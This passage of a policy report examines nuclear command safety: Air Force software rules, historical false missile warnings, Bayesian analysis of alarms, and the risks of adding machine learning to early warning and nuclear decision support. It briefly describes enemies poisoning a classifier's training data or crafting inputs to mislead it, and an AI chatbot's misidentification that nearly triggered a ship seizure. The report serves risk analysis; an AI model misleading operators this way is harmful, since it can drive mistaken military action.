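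The missiles stayed in their silos, so the default held. But the underground crews could not have carried out a valid launch order, though the Air Force said a command aircraft still could. The crews also could not have seen whether someone was trying to launch the missiles without authority. The five centres were supposed to back each other up, but they shared a communications network that one faulty computer could disrupt. The Air Force corrected the card. Blair later wrote that President Obama ordered a wider search for similar weaknesses, and that investigators found connections through which a hacker might have shut down the missiles' guidance. In a fail-safe system, a loss of contact should both block a launch and raise an alarm, because an intruder may have caused it.

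### Rules for software

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) covers software that can help target, arm, launch or make safe an Air Force nuclear weapon. A message that helps ready a weapon is a "critical signal" and must start with a deliberate act by an authorised person. The five rules below build on that manual and in places go beyond it.

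| Rule | What it prevents | Cost in readiness | How an auditor would see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or a malformed message counts as "no" | Noise, a dead line or a garbled order readying a weapon | Crews may reject a genuine order that arrives damaged | The system accepts a test message with missing or altered bits, or goes ahead unless someone objects |
| Authority expires | Someone reusing an old order or a stolen code | A force cut off from its leaders may lose the ability to retaliate | Last year's code still works, or a permission outlives the person's decision to withdraw it |
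| A crash or restart returns to the safe state | A half-finished launch sequence resuming by itself | A glitch in wartime sends the crew back to the first step | After a power cut, some function comes back armed |
| A model's output never serves as an enabling signal | A misreading or corrupted data readying a weapon | People have to act before the deadline | Tracing a signal backwards leads to a model before it leads to a person |
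| Links that only report cannot command | An intruder reaching the weapon through a monitoring line | Staff have to travel to make repairs or changes | Any message travels towards the weapon on that link |

As an example of what the first rule forbids, the manual describes a system that automatically readies a weapon unless the operator flips a switch to stop it. The rule also applies to program loading, so the system must treat a load as failed until it receives confirmation of success. Critical signals may not be all ones or all zeros, because a dead or stuck circuit is likely to produce those patterns. Valid signals must also differ in at least three bits, so that two flipped bits cannot turn one into another. Software may repair a damaged code only by a fixed mathematical method. Sending the order over several links recovers some of the lost readiness without loosening the check.

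To make authority expire unless it is renewed, the Department of the Air Force suggests a small separate device that switches off every critical function if regular "keep alive" messages from the main processor stop. In its manual, launching or releasing a weapon takes two distinct human actions, but withdrawing consent takes only one, and commands to make a weapon safe take priority over all other traffic.

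How long a permission should last depends on what it allows. Consent to arm can lapse within seconds, but a submarine's codes have to last the whole patrol, or an enemy could disarm the boat by cutting off its communications and waiting for the codes to expire. Any reserve post like the one in Perimeter would have the same problem. Renewing permissions also takes work. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a change of Minuteman launch codes at Minot Air Force Base in which a visit to a launch site could take up to 20 hours and required extra guards.

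To help detect software failures, the manual requires a hardware timer on each critical processor. When the timer gives a warning, the software must shut down in a controlled way and return to a safe state. If the software cannot correct a serious fault, all critical signals must stop. The Department of the Air Force states that none of its requirements reduces a weapon's reliability. That is hard to accept in full, because a system that stops on a serious fault will occasionally stop during a valid launch. Outsiders cannot measure this loss of reliability because, as Hayes notes, performance figures from American command tests remain classified. An auditor with access should cut the power at every step of the sequence, because the dangerous failures are those that occur partway through.

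The rule on models follows from how machine learning fails. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, list sudden failure in situations outside the training data, training data that an enemy has corrupted, and results that nobody can explain. Real data on nuclear attacks and warning failures are scarce, so developers have to simulate some of the training data. Engineers can test a strong link against the signals that accidents produce, but they have no comparable list of inputs that would mislead a large model.

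The existing manual lets software send the final launch or release signal automatically if people have already taken the required earlier steps, such as readying and authorising the weapon. This could allow not only a conventional program that runs a fixed sequence, but also a model that chooses the moment of launch. A designer who wants the rule to hold has to exclude models from that last step too.

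The manual does allow an automated system to make a weapon safe. If the same rule applied to a model, a wrong output could not ready a weapon, but an enemy who learned to trigger the output that makes weapons safe could disarm the force. The rule also would not solve the earlier problem of a person approving a launch because of what a model displayed.

Engineers can enforce the last rule physically by putting a transmitter but no receiver at the weapon's end of the link. Where equipment has to carry commands, the Department of the Air Force distinguishes parts that only pass on a protected signal from parts that can interpret or alter it. Parts that can interpret or alter the signal need the strictest checks, as does any software that shares memory with them. Relaxing this separation can be convenient. MilitarySpot reports that crews have begun sending new Minuteman codes from the launch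 control centre, which spares maintenance teams a visit to every silo. A link that can change a missile's codes does more than report, so it needs the same protection as the launch line.

An auditor should also ask who checked the software. For the most critical software, a separate organisation writes its own tests, hides them from the developers and reports any sign of sabotage directly to the Air Force's safety centre. A programme that cannot meet a requirement can apply for a deviation, so an auditor may learn more from the list of approved deviations than from the certificate. The 2020 edition of the manual also lets programmers modify older certified software under the standards that applied when it was first written, some of which date from the Cold War, if current development standards are not feasible. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*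 reports that the safety centre brought together more than 80 specialists in 2025 to rewrite the manual.

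## Testing whether a warning is real

Locks and codes offer no protection when a president believes a false alarm, so warning staff have to catch the error within minutes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation of the American system for the Senate, counted the conference calls in which officers discuss a detection. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine calls, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. If a threat still seems possible, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the time of the report, officers had convened four of these since the start of 1979, and had never convened the final stage, which includes the president.

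Many detections need checking because satellites detect launches by the heat of the rocket motor, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Less sensitive satellites would produce fewer false alarms but might miss a launch. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communication link failure also sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no record of these failures before June 1980.

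### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system classed them as a possible missile threat. Popular accounts of the event are dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of missiles and NORAD at its maximum alert level.

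*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Department of Defense, gives the episode only a few lines. It reports that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. It gives no certainty figure or duration and doesn't mention an alert. The missing impact points were good evidence that the alarm was false, because the computers were supposed to use a missile's path to estimate where it would land.

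The radar could detect missiles up to about 2,500 nautical miles away, and the moon is more than eighty times as far. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, so equipment that matches each echo to the latest pulse will miscalculate the moon's distance as within the radar's range for missiles. Engineers later improved the filters that reject such echoes.

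The station was also unfinished. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, it had begun initial operation only four days earlier, without the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms. Budget limits had delayed that radar, which contractors completed in July 1961. The Air Force's original specification, as Ray summarises it, required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects but did not mention the moon.

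### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard.

The satellites and radars had detected no launches. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the false data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to say it was confident that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the satellite check took six minutes. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M.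 Phone Call* (2012).

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live display. The archive says the usual explanation, that someone loaded the wrong training tape, is a distortion. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was supposed to run on an offline backup system. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm it got a $16 million off-site test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

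The details of the best-known story about this alarm are doubtful. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that a military assistant, William Odom, woke the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom rang back to say there were 2,200, then rang a third time to say it was a false alarm, one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone President Carter. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection links the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents another night call, on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon told Odom that a submarine had apparently fired a missile off Oregon. Gates's account may have merged several events. The figure of 2,200 matches neither the screens of November 1979 nor any count in the main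 records of June 1980.

### The faulty chip, 1980

The alarm of 3 June 1980 is the best documented of all. Podvig reconstructed it from declassified papers on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). The records disagree on some details, but the sequence was roughly this:

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | A screen at Strategic Air Command shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
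| 2 | The duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3–4 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything; crews stop their engines but stay on board |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | A Pentagon screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a first-stage conference; the display soon shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
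| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally answers "no" |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, then the bomber alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

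The fault was in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), Defence Secretary Harold Brown's memo to Carter, explains that NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers NORAD was sending to the other posts.

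Press accounts blamed a 46-cent chip, which is probably right but incomplete. Brown later told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles displayed at one command post for a few seconds on 28 May, or the six on a Pentagon screen on 6 June. Designers can learn more from the message format, which allowed a single wrong digit in a line test to look like an attack.

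After the first alarm, NORAD added software to catch a repeat and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error returned and the new software missed it. Bomber crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

NORAD ruled out an attack within three or four minutes, but the first alarm lasted 33 minutes, and the reason for the delay is unclear. Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer called the higher-level conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, and the timeline supports him, since the call led to another aircraft taking off. He suggests that the checklists needed an option for an officer who did not trust the display and could not explain what it was showing.

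NORAD changed the line-test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and installed a screen showing its outgoing messages. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a NORAD talking paper, records a new rule that Strategic Air Command would take no alert measures until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors. In 1985 the GAO found that false events were still occurring, and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands processed data differently.

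### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

The Soviet and Russian cases are harder to reconstruct because the accounts rely mainly on what participants said afterwards. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system reported an American missile launch and then several more, five in total by most accounts. Petrov judged the alarm false and reported it to his superiors as a system malfunction. In interviews he recalled deciding within about five minutes, then waiting more than twenty to be sure. The usual explanation is that the satellites detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

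Petrov is famous for reasoning that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, though Podvig says the truth is "a bit more complicated". The reasoning is sensible but not conclusive, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy the leadership. It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, because under the Soviet procedure described earlier, leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating. But he may well have prevented a dangerous alert in a very tense year.

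On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile fired from a submarine. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. According to most accounts, Russian officers dismissed the threat within about ten minutes, once tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin's statement is evidence that the warning reached him, but not that he considered ordering a launch, let alone that he came within minutes of one, as the popular version claims.

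### Why two kinds of sensor

American warning officers check satellite data against radar data. This principle is called dual phenomenology because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects. Sunlit clouds can look hot to a satellite and produce a false warning, and the moon can produce one on a radar, but neither produces a false warning on both. Hart and Goldwater call this cross-check a critical feature of the design.

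The cross-check works against only some of the errors that cause false alarms.

| Source of the error | Examples | Does a second kind of sensor help? |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor misreads something harmless | Moon echoes in 1960; sunlit clouds in 1983 | Yes, because the other sensor should detect nothing |
| The data go wrong after leaving the sensors | Simulated attack in 1979; faulty chip in 1980 | Only if officers can see the sensors' own data |
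| A real rocket is not part of an attack | Soviet training launches in March 1980; research rocket in 1995 | No, because both sensors correctly detect a rocket |

The Soviet training launches led to one of the four threat assessment conferences. A submarine crew fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands, and one seemed at first to be on a path that could reach the United States. Officers needed a better estimate of its path or advance notice of the exercise, because more sensors would only have confirmed that the missile existed.

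In 1979 and 1980, the false data appeared after the point where satellite and radar data were combined. Strategic Air Command could check a supposed submarine attack because it received satellite data and some radar data directly. The radars that watched for intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD, so when the screen showed 2,020 of these missiles, the command could not consult those radars directly. NORAD's message equipment was therefore a possible source of common-cause failure.

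### How much an alarm proves

Two alarms are worth much more than one only if they rarely fail together. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let a be the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm, d the chance that a sensor detects a real attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm on a day without one. After an alarm,

chance that the attack is real = ad / (ad + (1 − a)f).

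Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, that the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, as are any below without a named source. Over a million days, there would be about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so the chance that a given alarm is real is only about 1 per cent.

If a second sensor with the same performance is added and the two err independently, both will give a false alarm on only one day in 100 million, and two alarms will mean about a 99 per cent chance of attack. But if a shared cause, such as a faulty message processor, causes false alarms in both on one day in 100,000, false double alarms become about a thousand times as common. Two alarms then mean only about a 9 per cent chance of attack.

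In a crisis, officers might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand. That estimate greatly changes the probability that a warning is real, even though the sensors are the same.

| Evidence | Calm day (1 in 1,000,000) | Crisis day (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, with no second sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 99% | 99.999% |
| Two alarms, with a shared cause one day in 100,000 | 9% | 99% |
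| One alarm, while an independent second sensor detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

In the crisis column, the chance that a single alarm is real rises from 1 to 91 per cent only because people were already expecting an attack. Nobody can accurately measure how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the true chance were one in 10,000, the same alarm would mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because both sides move forces, test equipment and jam signals. If the sensor's false alarms rose to one day in 1,000, that alone would reduce the 91 per cent to about 50.

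The last row shows why the sensors' failure to detect missiles in June 1980 was such strong evidence against an attack. If a sensor that detects 99 per cent of attacks reports nothing, an attack is about a hundred times less likely. This holds only once the sensor has had time to detect the missiles, so a radar that detects nothing early in a suspected attack is only weak evidence against one.

The same calculation applies to Petrov's argument. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, while false alarms often show that few, then seeing five missiles lowers the odds of a real attack by a similar factor. The estimate depends on guessing the enemy's plans correctly.

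The example also assumes a generously low false alarm rate of one in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater reported took place within about 21 months, and none involved an attack. If such a conference were the only evidence of an attack on a calm day, the chance that the attack was real would be about 1 in 6,000. Any of these probabilities could serve as p in the launch threshold discussed earlier. Even two alarms in a crisis would leave p below a threshold of 0.999 if the sensors shared a fault.

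### Warnings from machine learning

Conventional, rule-based AI already helps combine early-warning data in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of nuclear and AI specialists. A machine-learning classifier would instead learn from examples what an attack looks like, but no state has ever carried out a large nuclear missile attack, though developers do have recordings of test launches. For newer missiles, Hruby and Miller suggest adding simulated heat signatures based on the physics of burning rocket fuel.

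Failures of the warning system itself are much harder to simulate. An engineer inventing faulty inputs in early 1980 would probably have thought of a dead communications line, but perhaps not of a false report that 220 missiles had already landed. If developers also test the model on data from the same simulator used to train it, a high score may show only that the model has learned how the simulator behaves.

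A classifier can also fail in conditions missing from its training data. On 5 October 1960, the rising moon caused a false alarm at the Thule radar. Training data collected there before that day could have covered only a few days of operation and might not have included a similar moonrise. A person can say that a strange pattern makes no sense, but a standard classifier has to divide its confidence among the categories its developers defined, so it can give one of them a high score even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

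Even a well-calibrated score can mislead if attacks are rarer in practice than in the training data. Suppose that developers train a model on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and that among examples scored 0.99, 99 in 100 are attacks. The score is then correct only if half of all events are attacks. On a calm day, when the prior chance of an attack is one in a million, the same score means a chance of about 1 in 10,000. On the crisis day, with a prior of one in a thousand, it means about 9 per cent. A screen that displays "99%" without this correction overstates the chance of an attack by a factor of about 10,000 in calm times, and officers who tend to defer to machines may not question it.

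An enemy can also create misleading data. Hruby and Miller explain that an enemy can corrupt a model's training data, or change an image in ways that people cannot see but that cause the model to misclassify it. Older warning systems were also vulnerable to deception. Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could feed false signals to the Greenland radar or black it out, but that officers could treat such interference as a possible sign of attack. But a subtle attack on a classifier might leave no visible interference.

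The errors of June 1980 were easy to spot because they were inconsistent. A model designed to merge all inputs into one coherent assessment might have removed the jumps and contradictions that made officers suspicious. Podvig argues that if a command post doubts an AI-generated assessment and calls NORAD, NORAD may not know how the model produced it either.

### What a better classifier would have to show

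Supporters of AI in early warning have a reasonable case that it could help identify false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in 2026 for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. Saltini and colleagues expect combining data in this way to cut false alarms and speed up confirmation. But Agahi warns that recognising a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on a political and military context the model may lack.

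The historical cases support part of this argument. A better classifier might have recognised the moon or sunlit clouds if its developers had trained it on similar examples. It would probably not have helped in 1979, when the false data were designed to look like an attack. In 1980, a simple program that compared the outgoing message with NORAD's own data could have caught the fault, and NORAD added one afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists recommends in its report that any proposed AI be compared with such alternatives, and notes that the United States has no known agreed guidance or metrics for doing so.

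The probability calculation shows that reducing the fault shared by both sensors would help more than reducing each sensor's own false alarms. On a calm day, if each sensor's own false alarms were cut tenfold but the shared fault remained, the chance that two alarms meant a real attack would stay at about 9 per cent. Cutting the shared fault tenfold would raise that chance to about 49 per cent. If a single fusion model processed both sensors' data and produced a false alarm on one day in 10,000, the chance of a real attack after two alarms would be only about 1 per cent, no higher than after one.

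A convincing test would have several parts:

1. Run the model alongside the existing system on the same live data, without showing its output to duty officers. Compare false alarms at the same detection rate, because any model can reduce them by missing more launches.
2. Leave whole missile types, seasons and satellites out of the training data, then test the model on them.
3. Feed it simulated attacks through the live channel, corrupted missile counts and moon echoes, and check whether it reports that it cannot judge them.
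4. Have an independent team try to make it report a false attack and miss a real one.
5. Check whether its scores match how often events turn out to be real, after correcting for how rare attacks are.
6. Record every case in which the model and an independent sensor make the same mistake.

Live running could show some benefits quickly. If the existing system produced 78 possible threats in a year, as in 1979, and the model produced 20 from the same data while still detecting every launch, that would be good evidence that the model raises fewer nuisance alarms. Testing for rare errors would take much longer. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of weapon safety, showing with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 10,000 would take about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years. Showing that a shared fault occurs on fewer than one day in 100,000 would take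 more than 800 years.

Developers would therefore have to use the system's design to argue that the sensors will not fail together. This argument is stronger if satellite and radar data pass through separate software, trained on separate data and connected by separate links. It is also stronger if officers can still see the raw readings on a screen that the model does not control.

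## Deciding which tasks AI may do

Early warning is only one of the jobs a state could give to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the security scholar Herbert Lin points out that machine learning is just another way of programming computers, so a nuclear force could use it anywhere it already uses a computer. Some uses are uncontroversial, such as a word processor that completes phrases in a report on warheads. At the other extreme, Lin considers it absurd to let AI make the launch decision. Designers have to decide which of the many tasks in between AI may do.

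### The public evidence at the end of 2026

In June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Participants with government experience at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop similarly said that much of the American command system is too old to run AI soon, and that the people responsible for it dislike taking risks.

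Lin wrote in 2025 that the public did not know how any country used AI for specific tasks in nuclear command. The rule-based programs that combine American warning data are a publicly known exception, but Lin writes mainly about machine learning.

The most ambitious public plan for warning is the Defense Innovation Unit's project to combine satellite, radar and other data. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the unit requested bids in September 2026 for software that also takes in live video and classified reports, and displays a result within five seconds. The software should attach a confidence score to each alert, which could then go to an analyst, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated command system. The request covers space and missile threats in general, and there is no public evidence that the output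 will feed the nuclear launch process. It could still do so indirectly, because some of the same satellites and radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning.

A chatbot's mistake in intelligence analysis has already come close to causing a military confrontation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report stated that it carried components for nuclear weapons. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified it. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the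 air when officials looked more closely and found the error. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The incident did not involve nuclear command, but leaders rely on such reports when they judge how dangerous a crisis has become.

The evidence on AI for decision support is mostly statements of interest. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command in 2024. Cotton said that AI could sharpen decisions and speed up data-sharing with allies, and that researchers should look for unintended ways it might influence nuclear decisions. A later commander, Admiral Richard Correll, said in August 2026 that an adversary's AI might speed up targeting and leave less time to decide, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.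 Neither statement shows that a model is advising anyone on nuclear use.

There is also no public proof that any state uses machine learning to plan nuclear strikes. Lin suggests that it could help with peacetime planning, for example by finding the best route for a cruise missile. The Pentagon has already used AI tools to help plan conventional operations in Iran.

Scharre and Depp name only one nuclear use of AI that is still making progress, network defence. Maintenance is also moving ahead. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging* reports that the Air Force wants a single AI interface for data on Minuteman III missiles, now spread across about 60 disconnected systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, uses AI to simulate how they age. Lin thinks AI could also help screen the people who handle nuclear weapons.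 The Department of Defense already reviews their conduct, finances and health continuously, and software could flag cases for a person to examine.

### Russia and China

Evidence about Russia and China is thinner and partly second-hand. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, cites a December 2024 interview with Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because nobody had yet fully studied the AI that his forces were introducing for some routine operations. His remark is evidence that Russia has begun using AI for routine work in its missile forces, and it does not rule out replacing humans in that decision later.

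China is building a layered warning network of satellites and long-range radars, and Western analysts think its joint command posts combine the data. Su and colleagues found nothing that directly links AI to this network. A Chinese imaging satellite that photographed an American naval base probably carries AI processors for recognising targets, but the satellite is used for reconnaissance. At the Federation's workshop, specialists on China said that its armed forces seemed to be moving towards "intelligent warfare" under an increasingly centralised command, but acknowledged that they had little public information to rely on.

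### Finding missiles before launch

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarming account than Scharre and Depp do. Drawing on contracts and commanders' statements, it reports that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, in which a state finds and disables enemy missiles before they take off, through means such as cyberattack, sabotage, and air or missile strikes. Much of the article concerns Rhombus Power, a firm with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. The firm has also tracked North Korean missile launches for an undisclosed government client.

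The contract is good evidence that the Pentagon is buying AI that could help to find missiles. The article's larger claim, that such software will soon guide strikes on nuclear forces, is an inference. One Rhombus product reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate, but that rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about. For example, a daily prediction that North Korea would not launch a missile would usually be right but useless. The firm's officials also claim that their software once calmed a dispute between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it appeared to be.

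The article and Scharre and Depp's judgement can both be right, because Scharre and Depp were discussing AI in America's own nuclear operations. Software that watches other countries' missiles belongs to intelligence and planning, which they list among the Pentagon's priorities. A list of permitted tasks that covers only nuclear command would therefore miss some of the danger. Lin gives the example of an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the country that lost them might think a nuclear attack was coming.

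### Tests for sorting tasks

According to Lin, an AI application in a nuclear setting is less risky if:

- a mistake would do little harm
- companies already use AI for something similar
- people have time to review the output
- people can check the output against a clear truth
- the rest of the system can work without the AI
- there is an independent way to limit the damage from the worst failure.

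The table applies four of these criteria to five tasks. The entries are rough judgements, not Lin's own ratings.

| Task | Harm from a mistake | Time to review | Can staff check the answer? | Can staff work without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which missile parts will fail | A late or wasted repair | Days or weeks | Yes, by inspecting the part | Yes |
| Planning a missile's route in peacetime | A weaker war plan | Months | Partly, by simulation | Yes |
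| Detecting intruders in a command network | A missed intruder, or a healthy link shut down | Seconds to hours | Often, but afterwards | Yes, more slowly |
| Combining sensor data during a suspected attack | A mistaken launch or a missed attack | Minutes | Probably too late | Only if they can see the raw data |
| Judging an enemy leader's intentions | A false picture of the whole crisis | Minutes to weeks | Rarely | Yes, if analysts keep their skills |

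Lin argues that the criteria are too different to put on one scale, so policymakers should count how many a task meets. But counting can mislead. Using software to combine warning data, for example, might meet four of the six criteria and still fail on harm and time, the two that matter most during an attack. Policymakers should rule out any task that fails on both, even if it meets the other four.

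In the case of the Chinese ship, identifying the cargo from a document looks like a reasonable job for AI, since companies do similar work and people had time to check the answer. The error became dangerous when the analyst circulated it in a format that officials were used to trusting. An assessor therefore also has to follow a model's output to the people who act on it.

Specialists disagree about whether early warning is a low-stakes or high-stakes use of AI. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop considered it low-stakes, at least where rule-based programs combine streams of data. They were more worried about generative AI, which produces new text or images, and about any AI in planning, targeting or decision support. The Federation's memo groups early warning with decision support as a high-stakes use. The memo's classification seems right, because the false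 alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from computers that used no machine learning.

The memo proposes a common framework for assessing AI in the American nuclear forces. Testers would measure how often a model produces false information, using realistic data, including secret data if necessary. They would watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on it to see how these affected both the model and its operators. Strategic Command would help write the framework and then apply it together with the Pentagon's AI office. As the main user, it would therefore have a large say in judging its own tools, whereas the Air Force has a separate organisation test its most critical software. The memo also does not specify how well a model must perform to pass.

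Su and colleagues suggest that states set stricter standards for riskier uses, as the European Union does for civilian systems in its AI Act. They also want states to include AI failures in any fail-safe review, in which a state checks its own nuclear systems for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Another proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling its vehicles conventional.

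Their most technical suggestion is a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear forces, modelled on a promise that technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The mechanism would help only if staff could carry on without the AI. Otherwise, switching it off during a suspected attack would leave them unable to tell what was happening, and an enemy might try to trigger the shutdown for that reason.

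### A maximum acceptable probability

These tests can rank tasks, but they do not set a limit on acceptable risk. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose setting one using an approach from nuclear power regulation. American regulators used to tell designers which safety features to install. After a major study in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they increasingly estimated how likely each chain of failures was. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. A regulator with such a target can let designers decide how to meet it.

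Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to agree on a similar limit for accidental launches, for example a 1 in 10 million chance per year. It would apply to any mix of AI and older equipment. They use "accidental" broadly, so the limit would also cover a mistaken launch.

To check a design, analysts would draw an event tree that starts with a failure, such as a model reporting a threat that does not exist, and branches at each safeguard. Backup systems may correct the data. If they do not, officers may catch the error by checking the original sensor readings. If the officers also miss it, staff may draw up strike recommendations against the false threat. The risk from that starting event is its frequency multiplied by the chance that every safeguard fails. Analysts repeat this for every starting event and add up the results. If the total exceeds the limit, the state has to remove some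 uses of AI or strengthen its safeguards.

All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that a serious false alarm occurs on average 0.5 times a year, that leaders wrongly approve a launch in 1 per cent of these cases, and that later checks fail to stop 10 per cent of the wrongly approved launches. The yearly risk is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.

Now suppose that AI halves the number of false alarms, but that leaders trust the remaining ones more and wrongly approve a launch in 3 per cent of cases:

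0.25 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00075, or 7.5 in 10,000.

The warning system has improved and the risk of a mistaken launch has risen by half. The table adds two variations.

| Design | Serious false alarms a year | Wrongful approval | Later checks fail | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 1% | 10% | 5 in 10,000 |
| AI halves alarms, leaders stay as careful | 0.25 | 1% | 10% | 2.5 in 10,000 |
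| AI halves alarms, leaders trust them more | 0.25 | 3% | 10% | 7.5 in 10,000 |
| As above, and later checks use the same AI output | 0.25 | 3% | 30% | 22.5 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the people doing the later checks see the same wrong assessment as the leader, so the safeguards have a common cause of failure.

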